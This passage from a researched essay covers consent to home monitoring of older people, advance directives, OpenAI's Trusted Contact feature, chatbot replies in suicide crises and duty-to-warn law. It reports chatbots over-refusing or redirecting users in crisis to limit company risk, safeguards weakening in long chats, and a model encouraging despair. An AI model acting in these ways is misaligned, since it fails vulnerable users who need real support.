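| Technology | Mothers open to using it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and her child disagreed, the child was in favour and the mother against. Three of the children were already considering a camera and said it wouldn't affect privacy at all, while their mothers strongly opposed cameras on privacy grounds. Both generations defined privacy in much the same way, but the mothers could name particular things they stood to lose. One would have been afraid to take food from the fridge that she wasn't supposed to eat. Another, who mentioned at the end of the interview that she was in love, said that children might think a woman crazy for being in love at her age, perhaps with another woman.

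This was a small study of people who weren't using the technology, and Meals on Wheels had left out women who showed signs of dementia, so it can't show whether someone like Mr Jenkins would have understood his bracelet. But all ten children were wrong, which suggests that a child's prediction is poor evidence about a parent without dementia. The interview also tested only whether people understood how the devices work now, and understanding is just one part of capacity. It is much harder for anyone to understand what a company may do with the data in five years.

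Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, interviewed 26 only children who lived in Europe, most of them with parents in China. They were divided over monitoring, even though they had no siblings to share the work and couldn't reach a parent quickly. A couple of them thought that serious decline or imminent danger could justify installing devices against a parent's wishes. One said that if a camera was definitely necessary and the parents were alert enough to object, it should be installed without telling them. But many others put their parents' wishes above health or their own peace of mind. One man imagined a parent objecting to heart-rate monitoring by saying, "You are my child, not my doctor." Many also thought secret installation was disrespectful.

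Another participant suspected that parents who say no may only be trying not to be a burden. That is sometimes true, but assuming so lets a child treat any refusal as consent. Tian and colleagues didn't interview the parents, so nobody knows which of these guesses were right. Families could borrow Berridge and Wetle's method and have someone with no stake in the answer explain the device to the parent alone and ask what the parent thinks of it.

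### Agreeing under threat of a care home

Consent requires a real choice as well as understanding. In the low-income apartments that Berridge studied earlier, some residents heard that the alternative to sensors was a nursing home. Whether this makes consent invalid depends on whether it is true, and on whose decision makes it true. Suppose a daughter can no longer get up three times a night and can't find paid help that she can afford. Telling her father that he may have to move gives him information he needs. The same words would be a threat if she would move him only to punish a refusal. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether the family has tried anything in between, such as a pendant alarm or a morning visit, and whether he can refuse the sensor without losing the help he already gets.

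Sensors may still be the best choice available. One interviewee in Tian and colleagues' study thought a parent might prefer them to a paid carer, because it is easier to turn off a device than to dismiss a person. She also doubted that families discuss carers thoroughly with their parents.

But accepting sensors may not keep someone at home. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* worried that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about moving out. Berridge and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of families living with dementia in which sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict the person's movement, take away privileges and visit less. Someone who accepts sensors to stay at home could therefore supply the evidence for a move. A promise about how the family will use the data would help, as it might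 for the 84-year-old who refused radar.

### Visitors and staff

A resident can't consent for everyone who comes into the room. A carer in *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* described a camera the community had installed to stop a father with mild cognitive impairment from getting lost. It also recorded the family's daily life in the living room. A son who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes.

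Visitors can at least leave if they know about the monitoring. Lahr and colleagues want staff to tell visitors about it if the data might identify them, but advise against signs on the outside of the door because these could stigmatise the patient. A notice inside the room, or an explanation from staff when visitors arrive, would probably meet both concerns.

Care workers can't leave so easily. The home in the Jenkins case was considering the same bracelets for its staff, partly to measure hours of care. A worker who signs a consent form to keep a job hasn't agreed very freely. Lahr and colleagues note that sensor records might also protect patients from abuse and staff from false accusations, so banning all records that involve staff could remove that protection. Negotiating limits on how the records are used is a better safeguard. For example, managers might be allowed to consult them after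 an injury, but not to time anyone's breaks.

### When sensors may be acceptable without valid consent

Some people can't consent and have left no instructions. Lahr and colleagues, who mostly work in psychiatry and ethics in Bern, observe that the need for monitoring rises as dementia gets worse, while the ability to consent falls. If a competent patient refuses a sensor, they think staff must deactivate it. But they would accept one for a patient who can't decide, is at high risk of falling and doesn't realise it. This is soft paternalism. Their example is a hospital sensor that alerts a nurse when such a patient starts to get out of bed. They set several conditions:

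- The patient is likely to benefit, and relatives help to establish what the patient would have wanted.
- The sensor is unobtrusive, doesn't readily identify anyone, and collects no more data than comparable systems.
- The hospital stores only what it needs, keeps it secure and considers deleting it automatically after a set time.
- Staff inform patients, relatives and carers about the recording, and a psychiatric hospital mentions the sensor in the treatment plan.
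- Nurses use the alarm to help patients do what they got up to do, and don't simply send them back to bed.
- Staff regularly reassess whether the patient still needs the sensor.

The condition about how nurses respond is easy to overlook. When the sensor alerts a nurse that a man has got up at night to use the toilet, he benefits if the nurse helps him walk there, but if the nurse puts him back to bed, the sensor has helped to restrain him.

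Lahr and colleagues also recommend making such sensors a clinical standard for people with dementia, especially those at increased risk of falling. This seems premature, since they describe the evidence of benefit as sparse. They see little direct harm in sensors that patients hardly notice. They also think it justifiable to assume that older generations would want their health data analysed, partly because people who didn't grow up with the internet may have little awareness of data privacy. That assumption seems doubtful, because control mattered to people of all ages in the survey by Berridge and colleagues. A patient with a sensor under the mattress also can't show discomfort by pulling at it, as Mr Jenkins could with his bracelet, so staff who use hidden sensors should look more carefully for other signs of unease.

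### Directives and the Ulysses contract

Relatives would have less to guess if people said beforehand what they wanted. In mental health care, the usual way to do this is a psychiatric advance directive. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, may write down while well what the early signs of a crisis look like, which drugs and hospitals they would accept, and whom staff should and shouldn't call. They may also name a person to decide for them. The legal force of these documents varies. In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal of treatment generally binds doctors, but they can override many refusals of psychiatric treatment once a patient is detained under the Mental Health Act.

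In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) propose that when a user first turns to a chatbot for mental health support, it offer to ask what behaviour might indicate a crisis and what would help, such as extra reality-checking or a suggestion to talk to a particular friend. A woman who has had suicidal thoughts for twelve years could record that talking about them is normal for her, but that setting a date is not. Pendse and colleagues haven't tested the idea and acknowledge that extra steps may put off people who came to a chatbot because it was easy.

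A Ulysses contract goes further, because the person asks others to hold them to their choice even if they later object. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs to be released. A woman who spends all her savings when she is manic might ask her doctor to admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, whatever she says at the time.

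If she then refuses to go, the doctor has to decide which of her wishes has authority. She wrote the earlier instruction when she was able to weigh the decision, and she knew from experience what an episode does to her. Ignoring it would abandon her to a state that she regards as an illness. But following it would mean that staff have to take her to hospital by force while she is refusing. She may have changed her mind for good reasons since she signed, and the people who say she is manic may just find her difficult.

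Philosophers have argued about a similar conflict in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems very happy. Suppose that, before she became ill, she had asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin thinks they should follow her instruction, because autonomy includes shaping one's whole life by one's own convictions. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this view neglects the interests of Margo as she is now.

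People are likely to recover from a manic or suicidal crisis, but not from advanced dementia. After a crisis, they can usually say whether the intervention was right and rewrite their instructions. This makes it reasonable to give their earlier wishes authority for a short time, particularly if they have approved of a similar intervention in hindsight. A person with advanced dementia will not recover to give that approval, so their present distress should count for more.

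If Mr Jenkins had signed a form at 75 agreeing to a tracker, the form would show that he once accepted the idea, but it wouldn't justify strapping a bracelet on him while he clasps his hands to prevent it. An earlier refusal is easier to respect because doing so requires no force, although he might not have foreseen the danger he is in now.

A Ulysses contract should also specify which signs trigger it, who has to confirm them, what others may do, when their permission ends, and how the person can cancel the contract while well.

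### Trusted Contact, step by step

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a much milder advance arrangement, Trusted Contact. The launch announcement and a newer help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, explain how it works:

1. An adult user opts in by naming one other adult in the settings.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays inactive until they do.
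3. If automated monitoring detects a possible serious suicide risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers find a serious concern, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.
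6. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also ask to leave.

The announcement gave talk of self-harm as the trigger, while the help page refers to suicide, which seems narrower.

The warning in step 3 is probably the best protection for the user, who can call the friend and explain in their own words before OpenAI sends a message. If no warning appears, the friend gets no message. The process may be too slow for someone about to act, and OpenAI says the process isn't an emergency service.

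The user has less control over what happens after the message. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, to consider reaching another trusted person if the user doesn't answer, and to call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. So a user who agreed to a check-in from a friend may end up with an ambulance or the police at the door. OpenAI sensibly recommends that the user and the contact discuss beforehand what kind of check-in would help, but ChatGPT's settings record only whom to tell, not what the user wants that person to do. A fuller directive of the kind Pendse and colleagues propose could record both.

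### Does free removal defeat the purpose?

Users can release themselves from Trusted Contact, so it isn't a Ulysses contract. Someone who sees the warning can open the settings and remove the contact. OpenAI doesn't explain in its help pages whether this stops a review that has already begun. So the feature may fail when a user in crisis is most determined to be left alone.

Making removal harder would probably achieve little, though. A determined user could switch to another chatbot or write less openly next time. Many people in a suicidal crisis are ambivalent, and some will leave the contact in place. A contact whom users couldn't remove would also deter cautious people from signing up and trap anyone who had chosen badly. An optional delay would be a reasonable compromise. Users who know they push people away when they feel worst could choose, while well, to have a removal take effect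 only after a day.

When a user removes a trusted contact, the contact receives a brief message saying so, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. A good friend who gets this message in the middle of the night may guess that something is wrong and phone.

For someone with an abusive partner, the same message could be dangerous. A controlling man might pressure his wife into naming him as her contact, or pick up her unlocked phone and fill in the form himself. He would find out if she had talked about suicide, and could use this against her in a custody dispute even without a transcript. He would also find out if she removed him. Letting users remove a contact without notifying the contact would be safer, as would asking in the warning whether it is safe to tell this person tonight. The optional delay should be off by default, and because an abuser could insist on switching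 it on, a user who feels unsafe should be able to cancel it.

Each account can have only one trusted contact, and someone whose crisis began with a break-up may have named the partner who just left. A contact who wants to leave after accepting must write to OpenAI's support staff, and according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, the removal may take up to a week. Until then, an alert might go to someone who no longer wants the role.

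### People who never find the setting

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can help only users who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about the feature, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT said that it saw no such feature and that she might be thinking of another app.

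An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice conversations. She said ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and are in significant distress. She described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

A suggestion to name someone comes late if it is made during a crisis, because the user still has to choose a person and wait for them to accept. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups, who had experience of suicidal thoughts or attempts, wanted to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

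Whiteside thinks Trusted Contact could suit people like these, who already know that human contact helps them. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and the feature requires them to ask somebody for a favour.

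Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally like chatbots to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. A question at sign-up, like the one on a doctor's form asking for an emergency contact, would take most people a few seconds. It would still leave out people who have nobody to name, and for them the chatbot's reply and a crisis line may be the only immediate help.

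## What a chatbot should do inside a crisis conversation

A chatbot's own replies are low on the intervention ladder, but they can still do harm. Someone who has just admitted for the first time that they want to die may never say it again if the reply is cold.

### Seven responses and what they cost

| Response | What it protects | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly about suicide | Clears up what an ambiguous message means | Can feel like a screening test |
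| Listening | Keeps the user talking and less alone | Can dwell on despair or replace a call to a friend |
| Giving a helpline | Offers a trained person at any hour | Can feel like a brush-off |
| Refusing dangerous information | Keeps the means of self-harm further away during the crisis | May withhold something an ordinary user needs to stay safe |
| Suggesting a break | Interrupts a long, circular session | May send away someone who has nobody else awake |
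| Switching to a stricter model | Brings more careful replies when the risk is high | The chatbot's manner changes without warning |
| Ending the chat | Stops a model that has begun to do harm | Leaves the user alone at a very bad moment |

Asking about suicidal thoughts is standard practice among people who help in a crisis. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), in which a trained member of the public asks whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. OpenAI gives trusted contacts similar advice. It is hard to know how far to rely on the answer, because some people hide suicidal thoughts for fear of the police or a forced stay in hospital, and the danger can rise and fall within a single conversation.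 A "no" should lower the chatbot's estimate of the risk, but the chatbot should still be ready to return to the subject.

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a helpline number isn't a safety plan. Clinicians write a safety plan with the patient, and it lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the means of suicide harder to reach. A chatbot that helped with even half of that would offer considerably more than a number.

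The main reason to suggest a break or switch models is that safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged. When Anthropic tested its models in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. In another test, which resembles a switch of models, Anthropic had its models take over partway through real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. These are Anthropic's own tests, but they suggest that a better model can often respond well even after a conversation has gone wrong.

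A break may suit someone who has spent four hours going over the same quarrel, but it is a poor response to someone who has just said they want to die. Ending the chat is worse, and Saltz and Leibowicz think cutting off a user in a crisis may itself be harmful. If the model has started to encourage the user's despair, the provider should stop it, but could do so by switching models and keeping the conversation open.

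### The argument that cautious chatbots fail users

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have built some chatbots to protect the company more than the user. These chatbots answer a mild question, such as how to feel less sad, but respond to a dangerous one with a refusal or a standard helpline message. This keeps unreliable advice away from users and lowers the developer's legal risk, but it withdraws support when people need it most, and some of them have nobody else. A teenager who describes their distress for the first time and gets a standard message in reply may decide not to ask anyone for help again.

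One proposal is to model the chatbot on community helpers, the teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians who learn to notice warning signs, calm people down and connect them with help. A chatbot in this role would ask about risk and respond in proportion to it. It would keep talking before and during a referral, and would work with the user to find help they could realistically use, such as a local support group or advice on housing. If the user was willing, it would help them write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. Practising the call seems especially useful, since many people get the number and never ring it.

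Kaveladze and colleagues want the chatbot to be open about privacy and its own limits, to say that trained people are more reliable, and to recommend emergency care when appropriate even if the user objects. They limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents.

They also suggest that governments could shield developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. Half of the 14 authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot and could benefit from this protection. Two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. They disclose all this, and it doesn't make them wrong. A bigger weakness is that they offer no trial in which an engaged chatbot did better than a cautious one.

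They acknowledge that a sudden change into a sober helper may be jarring for a young user who has been chatting for months with a comic alien, but the alien character is poorly suited to handling a suicidal crisis. Any switch to a stricter model could have the same effect. The chatbot could at least say that it is dropping the character and explain why.

### What 53 people did after turning to a chatbot

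In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis what happened next. All ten authors later co-wrote the argument for community helpers, so their study isn't independent support for it.

The researchers recruited participants in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit. Participants had to be adults in the United States who had turned to AI when their emotions overwhelmed their usual ways of coping, with or without suicidal thoughts. The 53 people who gave valid answers each described one memorable occasion in a survey that took about 45 minutes on average, and each received a $50 gift card. Three researchers coded what had set off the crisis, why the person chose AI, what they asked for and what they did afterwards. The team also interviewed 16 clinicians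 and mental health advocates.

About a third of the respondents feared that other people would judge them, about a third had no access to a professional or a friend at the time, and roughly a quarter didn't want to be a burden. The most common use of the chatbot was to vent.

Afterwards, 60% took what Ajmani and colleagues call an evidence-based positive action: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One person described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through until morning, when they could call their therapist. Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one respondent found the repetition frustrating.

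The 60% figure includes people who used a coping technique on their own. Only 38%, or about 20 of the 53 people, contacted another person or sought professional care. Just four described active suicidal thoughts, and the most common trigger was relationship trouble, so the study provides little evidence about the most dangerous moments.

The study also can't show that the chatbots caused any of these actions, because it had no control group. The person who called a therapist in the morning might have done so anyway. Researchers would need to compare the respondents with similar people who had no chatbot or used one that replied differently. Respondents relied on memory, and the researchers didn't see the conversations, so they couldn't check which replies had helped. The sample also excluded anyone who had died, and people who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience were probably less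 likely to respond.

The helpline finding has similar limits. Over half the respondents had never tried a helpline, and chatbots may attract people who dislike phoning one. Even in a random sample, zero out of 53 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The study is still decent evidence that some people go from a chatbot to a human, and that repeating a phone number can put people off.

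### Reliance and delay

A supportive conversation can also be too comfortable. The respondents liked having a listener that wouldn't judge them or feel burdened, but these qualities make it easier not to tell anyone else. One expert interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues, who runs a support group for obsessive compulsive disorder, thought that human connection was more worthwhile because it was harder. They also warned that seeking reassurance is a common compulsion. A chatbot can supply reassurance without limit, so a kind answer may worsen the disorder, and encouraging the person to tolerate uncertainty might help more.

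Comfort can also delay human help. Someone who feels calmer at two in the morning may decide not to wake their partner. The people who went to sleep after talking to a chatbot may have got safely through the night, or they may have put off telling somebody who needed to know. One respondent regularly used a chatbot to get out of bed but was too embarrassed to admit it, so the people around them were less likely to notice how bad things were.

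Ajmani and colleagues accept that it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot is leading a user to human help or replacing it. They want systems to look for repeated crisis disclosures and sustained avoidance of other people, and then to nudge the user towards a wider range of support. That requires the system to remember earlier crises, which brings back the privacy problem with long-term tracking. OpenAI has started to treat emotional reliance as a safety matter and now includes it in its standard tests of new models.

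Those who favour engagement are mostly worried about the night of the crisis, while those who fear reliance are mostly worried about the longer term. On that night, a user who relies too much on a chatbot is in less danger than one who has nobody to talk to, so the chatbot should keep talking. If the user has had five such nights in a month, it should press harder for them to involve someone else. It should encourage human contact on the first night too, because there may not be time to wait for a pattern.

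### How the developers' rules differ

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition has a section on mental health, and OpenAI later added stricter rules for under-18s. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the standing instructions Anthropic gave that model in its own apps from 1 September 2026. Both companies want their models to reply warmly, without diagnosing the user or confirming delusions, and to encourage contact with other people, but they differ on several points that matter in a crisis.

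OpenAI tells its models that in mental health discussions they "should never change or quit the conversation". Google takes nearly the opposite approach, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared company policies in February 2026. If Google's software rates a message as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. Anthropic's approach is closer to OpenAI's. Its software displays a banner with crisis services, and its protocol calls for Claude to remain supportive.

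Claude also has a tool for ending conversations, but the published prompt no longer mentions it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the rules for the tool are now in a part of the prompt that the published version leaves out. When he asked Claude about them, it described ending a chat as a last resort for persistent abuse or harmful behaviour. Readers of the published prompt therefore can't tell whether Claude could end a chat with someone in crisis.

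Kaveladze and colleagues' criticism applies more to Google's rule, as reported, than to the other two. But a chatbot may not follow its rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

**Asking about risk.** OpenAI's sample reply to a user who says they might kill themselves offers sympathy, suggests contacting someone they trust and lists two crisis services, but asks no questions. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) went further and told Claude Opus 4.7 to avoid "safety assessment questions" if it suspected a crisis. The September instructions for Fable 5.1 neither forbid nor require such questions.

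OpenAI wants the user to feel heard, and its sample reply calls their feelings "completely understandable". Anthropic is more worried about making despair worse, so it tells Claude not to reflect painful feelings back in a way that amplifies them and never to agree that self-harm helps. Willison's comparison shows that Anthropic dropped some rules against encouraging dependence, including one against inviting the user to keep talking. Those rules might have reduced reliance, but they could have made Claude seem distant to someone who had just confided in it.

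OpenAI's sample reply calls the American 988 line confidential, but Anthropic forbids Claude from making firm promises about confidentiality or whether authorities will get involved. Anthropic's rule is better, because some hotlines call the police when they think the danger is imminent, and a user who relied on a promise of confidentiality could reasonably feel betrayed.

Both companies restrict information that could help someone hurt themselves. Anthropic also tells Claude not to name any method while discussing a safety plan, even to say what the user should put out of reach, because the mention might be a trigger. This is a reasonable precaution for a system that can't see how the user reacts, but it means Claude can discuss an important part of a safety plan only in general terms.

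**The user's own wishes.** OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Users can explicitly override its default guidance on mental health conversations, so the woman who has had suicidal thoughts for twelve years could ask ChatGPT to stop repeating a helpline number. They can't override the rule that the model must not undermine their relationships with other people. Anthropic tells Claude to respect informed decisions but to keep the option of getting help open. Claude should acknowledge a person's bad experience with a crisis service without agreeing that all future help will be bad too.

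Many people also use these models through other companies' products. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own apps, not to other developers' products built on Claude. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to talk of suicide and self-harm, and dealt with this largely by changing the prompt. A companion app built on the same model wouldn't automatically get that correction. Meta also leaves much to developers, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, who describe a filter it supplies for blocking content that encourages self-harm.

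### A man who asks about his painkillers

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot, "I lost my job today and my back is agony. Can I take my next painkiller early?" He is probably just in pain and having an awful day, but he might be in danger.

If someone mentions a difficult experience and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Anthropic tells Claude to withhold the information and address the distress. Medication is one of the examples, so on a strict reading Claude should not answer the man's question about his painkillers. He may then guess, which is also dangerous. The wording also allows Claude to decide that his question is too ordinary for the rule to apply.

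OpenAI's rules for medical questions allow general information, along with advice to see a professional if needed. If ChatGPT knew nothing else about him, it could tell him to follow the label and ask a pharmacist, but his earlier messages might change that. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious danger from one chat to another for a limited time. If he had written last week that his family would be better off without him, ChatGPT should be more careful tonight.

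OpenAI reports that these changes improved safe responses by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm across several conversations, but doesn't give the starting rate. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. OpenAI doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes.

Under Google's rule, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe it, he would get an ordinary answer about his painkillers if the software rated his message low-risk, but crisis resources and no help with his back if it rated the message high-risk. Kaveladze and colleagues would have the chatbot ask him about his risk if it treated his job loss and pain as warning signs.

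The best reply would be safe whether or not he is suicidal. The chatbot should tell him not to take the next dose earlier than his prescription or the label allows, and to call a pharmacist or doctor if he can't manage the pain. It should say it is sorry about his job and ask whether he has had any thoughts of hurting himself. Anthropic's April instructions would have discouraged that question, although it puts very little burden on him. If he says no, they can return to his back or his job. If he says yes, the chatbot should ask whether he is in immediate danger and who could be with him tonight.

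## Telling parents or police without the user's consent

If the man with the painkillers answers that he wants to die tonight and refuses to call anyone, the provider has to decide whether to tell somebody without his consent. Telling somebody might save his life, but it would also teach him, and anyone who hears about it, that an honest answer to the question can be reported without consent.

### Why protection depends on privacy

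People disclose danger when they expect privacy. If they stop expecting it, the danger remains, but nobody hears about it. A provider that often breaks confidences will therefore get fewer warnings to act on.

Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) estimated the size of this effect in a trial with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student heard a recording of an imaginary doctor's appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The share who said they would go back to this doctor was 72% after the complete promise, 62% after the promise with exceptions, and 53% after no promise.

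The doctor who admitted to exceptions to confidentiality lost some trust but kept more than the doctor who said nothing. The appointment was imaginary and a chatbot isn't a doctor, but the result suggests that a provider should tell users beforehand when it would break a confidence, even if some of them then hold back.

Telling others without consent may discourage people from confiding in chatbots more than in doctors, because Ajmani and colleagues found that many people in a crisis choose a chatbot out of fear of what others would think. But a promise never to tell anyone would go too far. More users would reveal that someone was in danger, but the provider couldn't alert anyone even in the most serious cases.

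### What happened in the Tarasoff case

The best-known legal rule on breaking a confidence comes from a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that the clinicians decided he needed to be confined and notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

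In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient, the California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Lawyers often call this the duty to warn, although a warning is only one way to fulfil it.

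By Lior's count, 29 American states now impose such a duty and 17 others allow therapists to disclose a threat without requiring them to. In California, a therapist can fulfil the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

The facts of the Tarasoff case support disclosure less clearly than its fame suggests. The clinicians told the police, who talked to Poddar and released him, but no one warned Tarasoff, who had the strongest reason to act on a warning.

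One of the judges, William Clark, dissented. He expected that if therapists had to report violent patients, fewer would seek treatment, those who came would say less, and violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing states that adopted such laws at different times, and found that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. That seems high, since psychiatric patients commit only a small share of homicides, and the states may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. Still, his finding is a reason not to assume that a duty to disclose saves lives.

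### Does the rule fit an AI company?

American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. Much of the legal argument about chatbots is over whether a company has a similar relationship with its users.

| | Therapist | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Treats a patient in person | Supplies a service to someone it may never have spoken to |
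| Training | Clinical, though violence is hard for anyone to predict | Software, and reviewers who usually aren't clinicians |
| Scale | Dozens of patients | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Possible victim | Sometimes identifiable | Often nobody in particular |
| Knowledge | What the patient says in sessions | A written record, which staff may have read |
| Means to act | Warn the victim, call the police, seek confinement | Call the police, alert a contact, close the account |

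The biggest difference between a therapist and a company's reviewer is that the reviewer has no clinical relationship with the user. A therapist who hears a threat can ask what the patient meant and see them again. A reviewer usually can't ask the user anything, and the transcript may come from someone testing the system or writing a crime novel. Reviewers' lack of training matters less, because even trained therapists predict violence badly and a company can hire clinicians to help.

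A company's large number of users is a good argument against making it liable for every dangerous user it fails to notice. That argument is much weaker once staff have read a particular conversation and discussed whether to call the police, because the company then knows about a specific person and is able to make the call.

Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* proposes a narrow duty to report that would begin only after software has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. Companies might respond by monitoring less, since they can't report what they don't know. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness. But a duty that begins with human review also gives companies a reason to leave the reviewing to software, so it would have to require people to review the most serious flags.

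Lior also argues that AI companies can justify disclosure more easily than therapists can, because the law protects the confidentiality of chats less. This may be legally right, but it is morally doubtful, because a user who types her worst thoughts into a chat may be relying on privacy as much as any patient. If the law protects her less, she also has less protection against misuse of whatever the company passes on.

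### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Disclosure is easier to justify when the danger is to somebody else. A person who risks their own life is deciding about something that belongs to them, so overriding them requires a soft paternalist reason to doubt the choice. Someone who plans to shoot a classmate has no such claim to be left alone, and a calm, well-informed plan is more alarming than an impulsive or confused one.

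The suicidal user is also part of the conversation, so the chatbot can ask them questions and they can accept help. The classmate isn't, and can't take precautions against a threat they don't know about. Sending police to a suicidal person also burdens the person the visit is meant to help, and such visits can go badly, whereas a justified report of planned violence mainly burdens the person who created the danger.

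A California appeal court made a similar distinction soon after *Tarasoff*, in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978). The parents of a young woman who had killed herself sued her psychiatrist, partly because he hadn't warned them. The court declined to extend the duty to warn to suicide, though it accepted that a psychiatrist may have to take other reasonable steps to protect a suicidal patient. That distinction seems sensible for chatbots too. A provider can have a duty to reply carefully to a suicidal user and to have a person read the flagged conversation, without having a duty to contact anyone else.

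Lior would consider going further and warning the authorities or designated relatives in some cases of self-harm, depending on the user's age and circumstances. In one example, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025, sued Google. He alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. If this is true, Google could have done a good deal before calling the police, starting with having someone read the flags.

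Danger to oneself isn't always separate from danger to others, since some people who plan to die also plan to kill others first. The case for reporting threats to others also depends on the threat being real. A mistaken report can bring police to the home of a novelist, or of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has violent thoughts that horrify them and that they would never act on.

### When OpenAI calls the police

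In August 2025, OpenAI's position was that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but not about a risk of self-harm. This still seems to be the policy for adults. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting violence, but the February 2026 letter explaining the change doesn't extend police referral to self-harm, and Trusted Contact alerts a friend, not the police.

OpenAI treats minors differently. In September 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

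The rule for adults respects people like the woman who has had suicidal thoughts for twelve years and wants to talk about them. It is harder to defend for a man who has said he will act within the hour, has stopped replying and has no trusted contact. The soft paternalist case for stepping in applies to him. A mental health crisis team, where one exists, would often be a better choice than the police. But the company would need to know where he is, and his account may contain only an email address and a rough location.

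### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. The parent can set quiet hours and switch off some features but can't read the conversations. If software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review it. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, with only as much information as the parent needs to help. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

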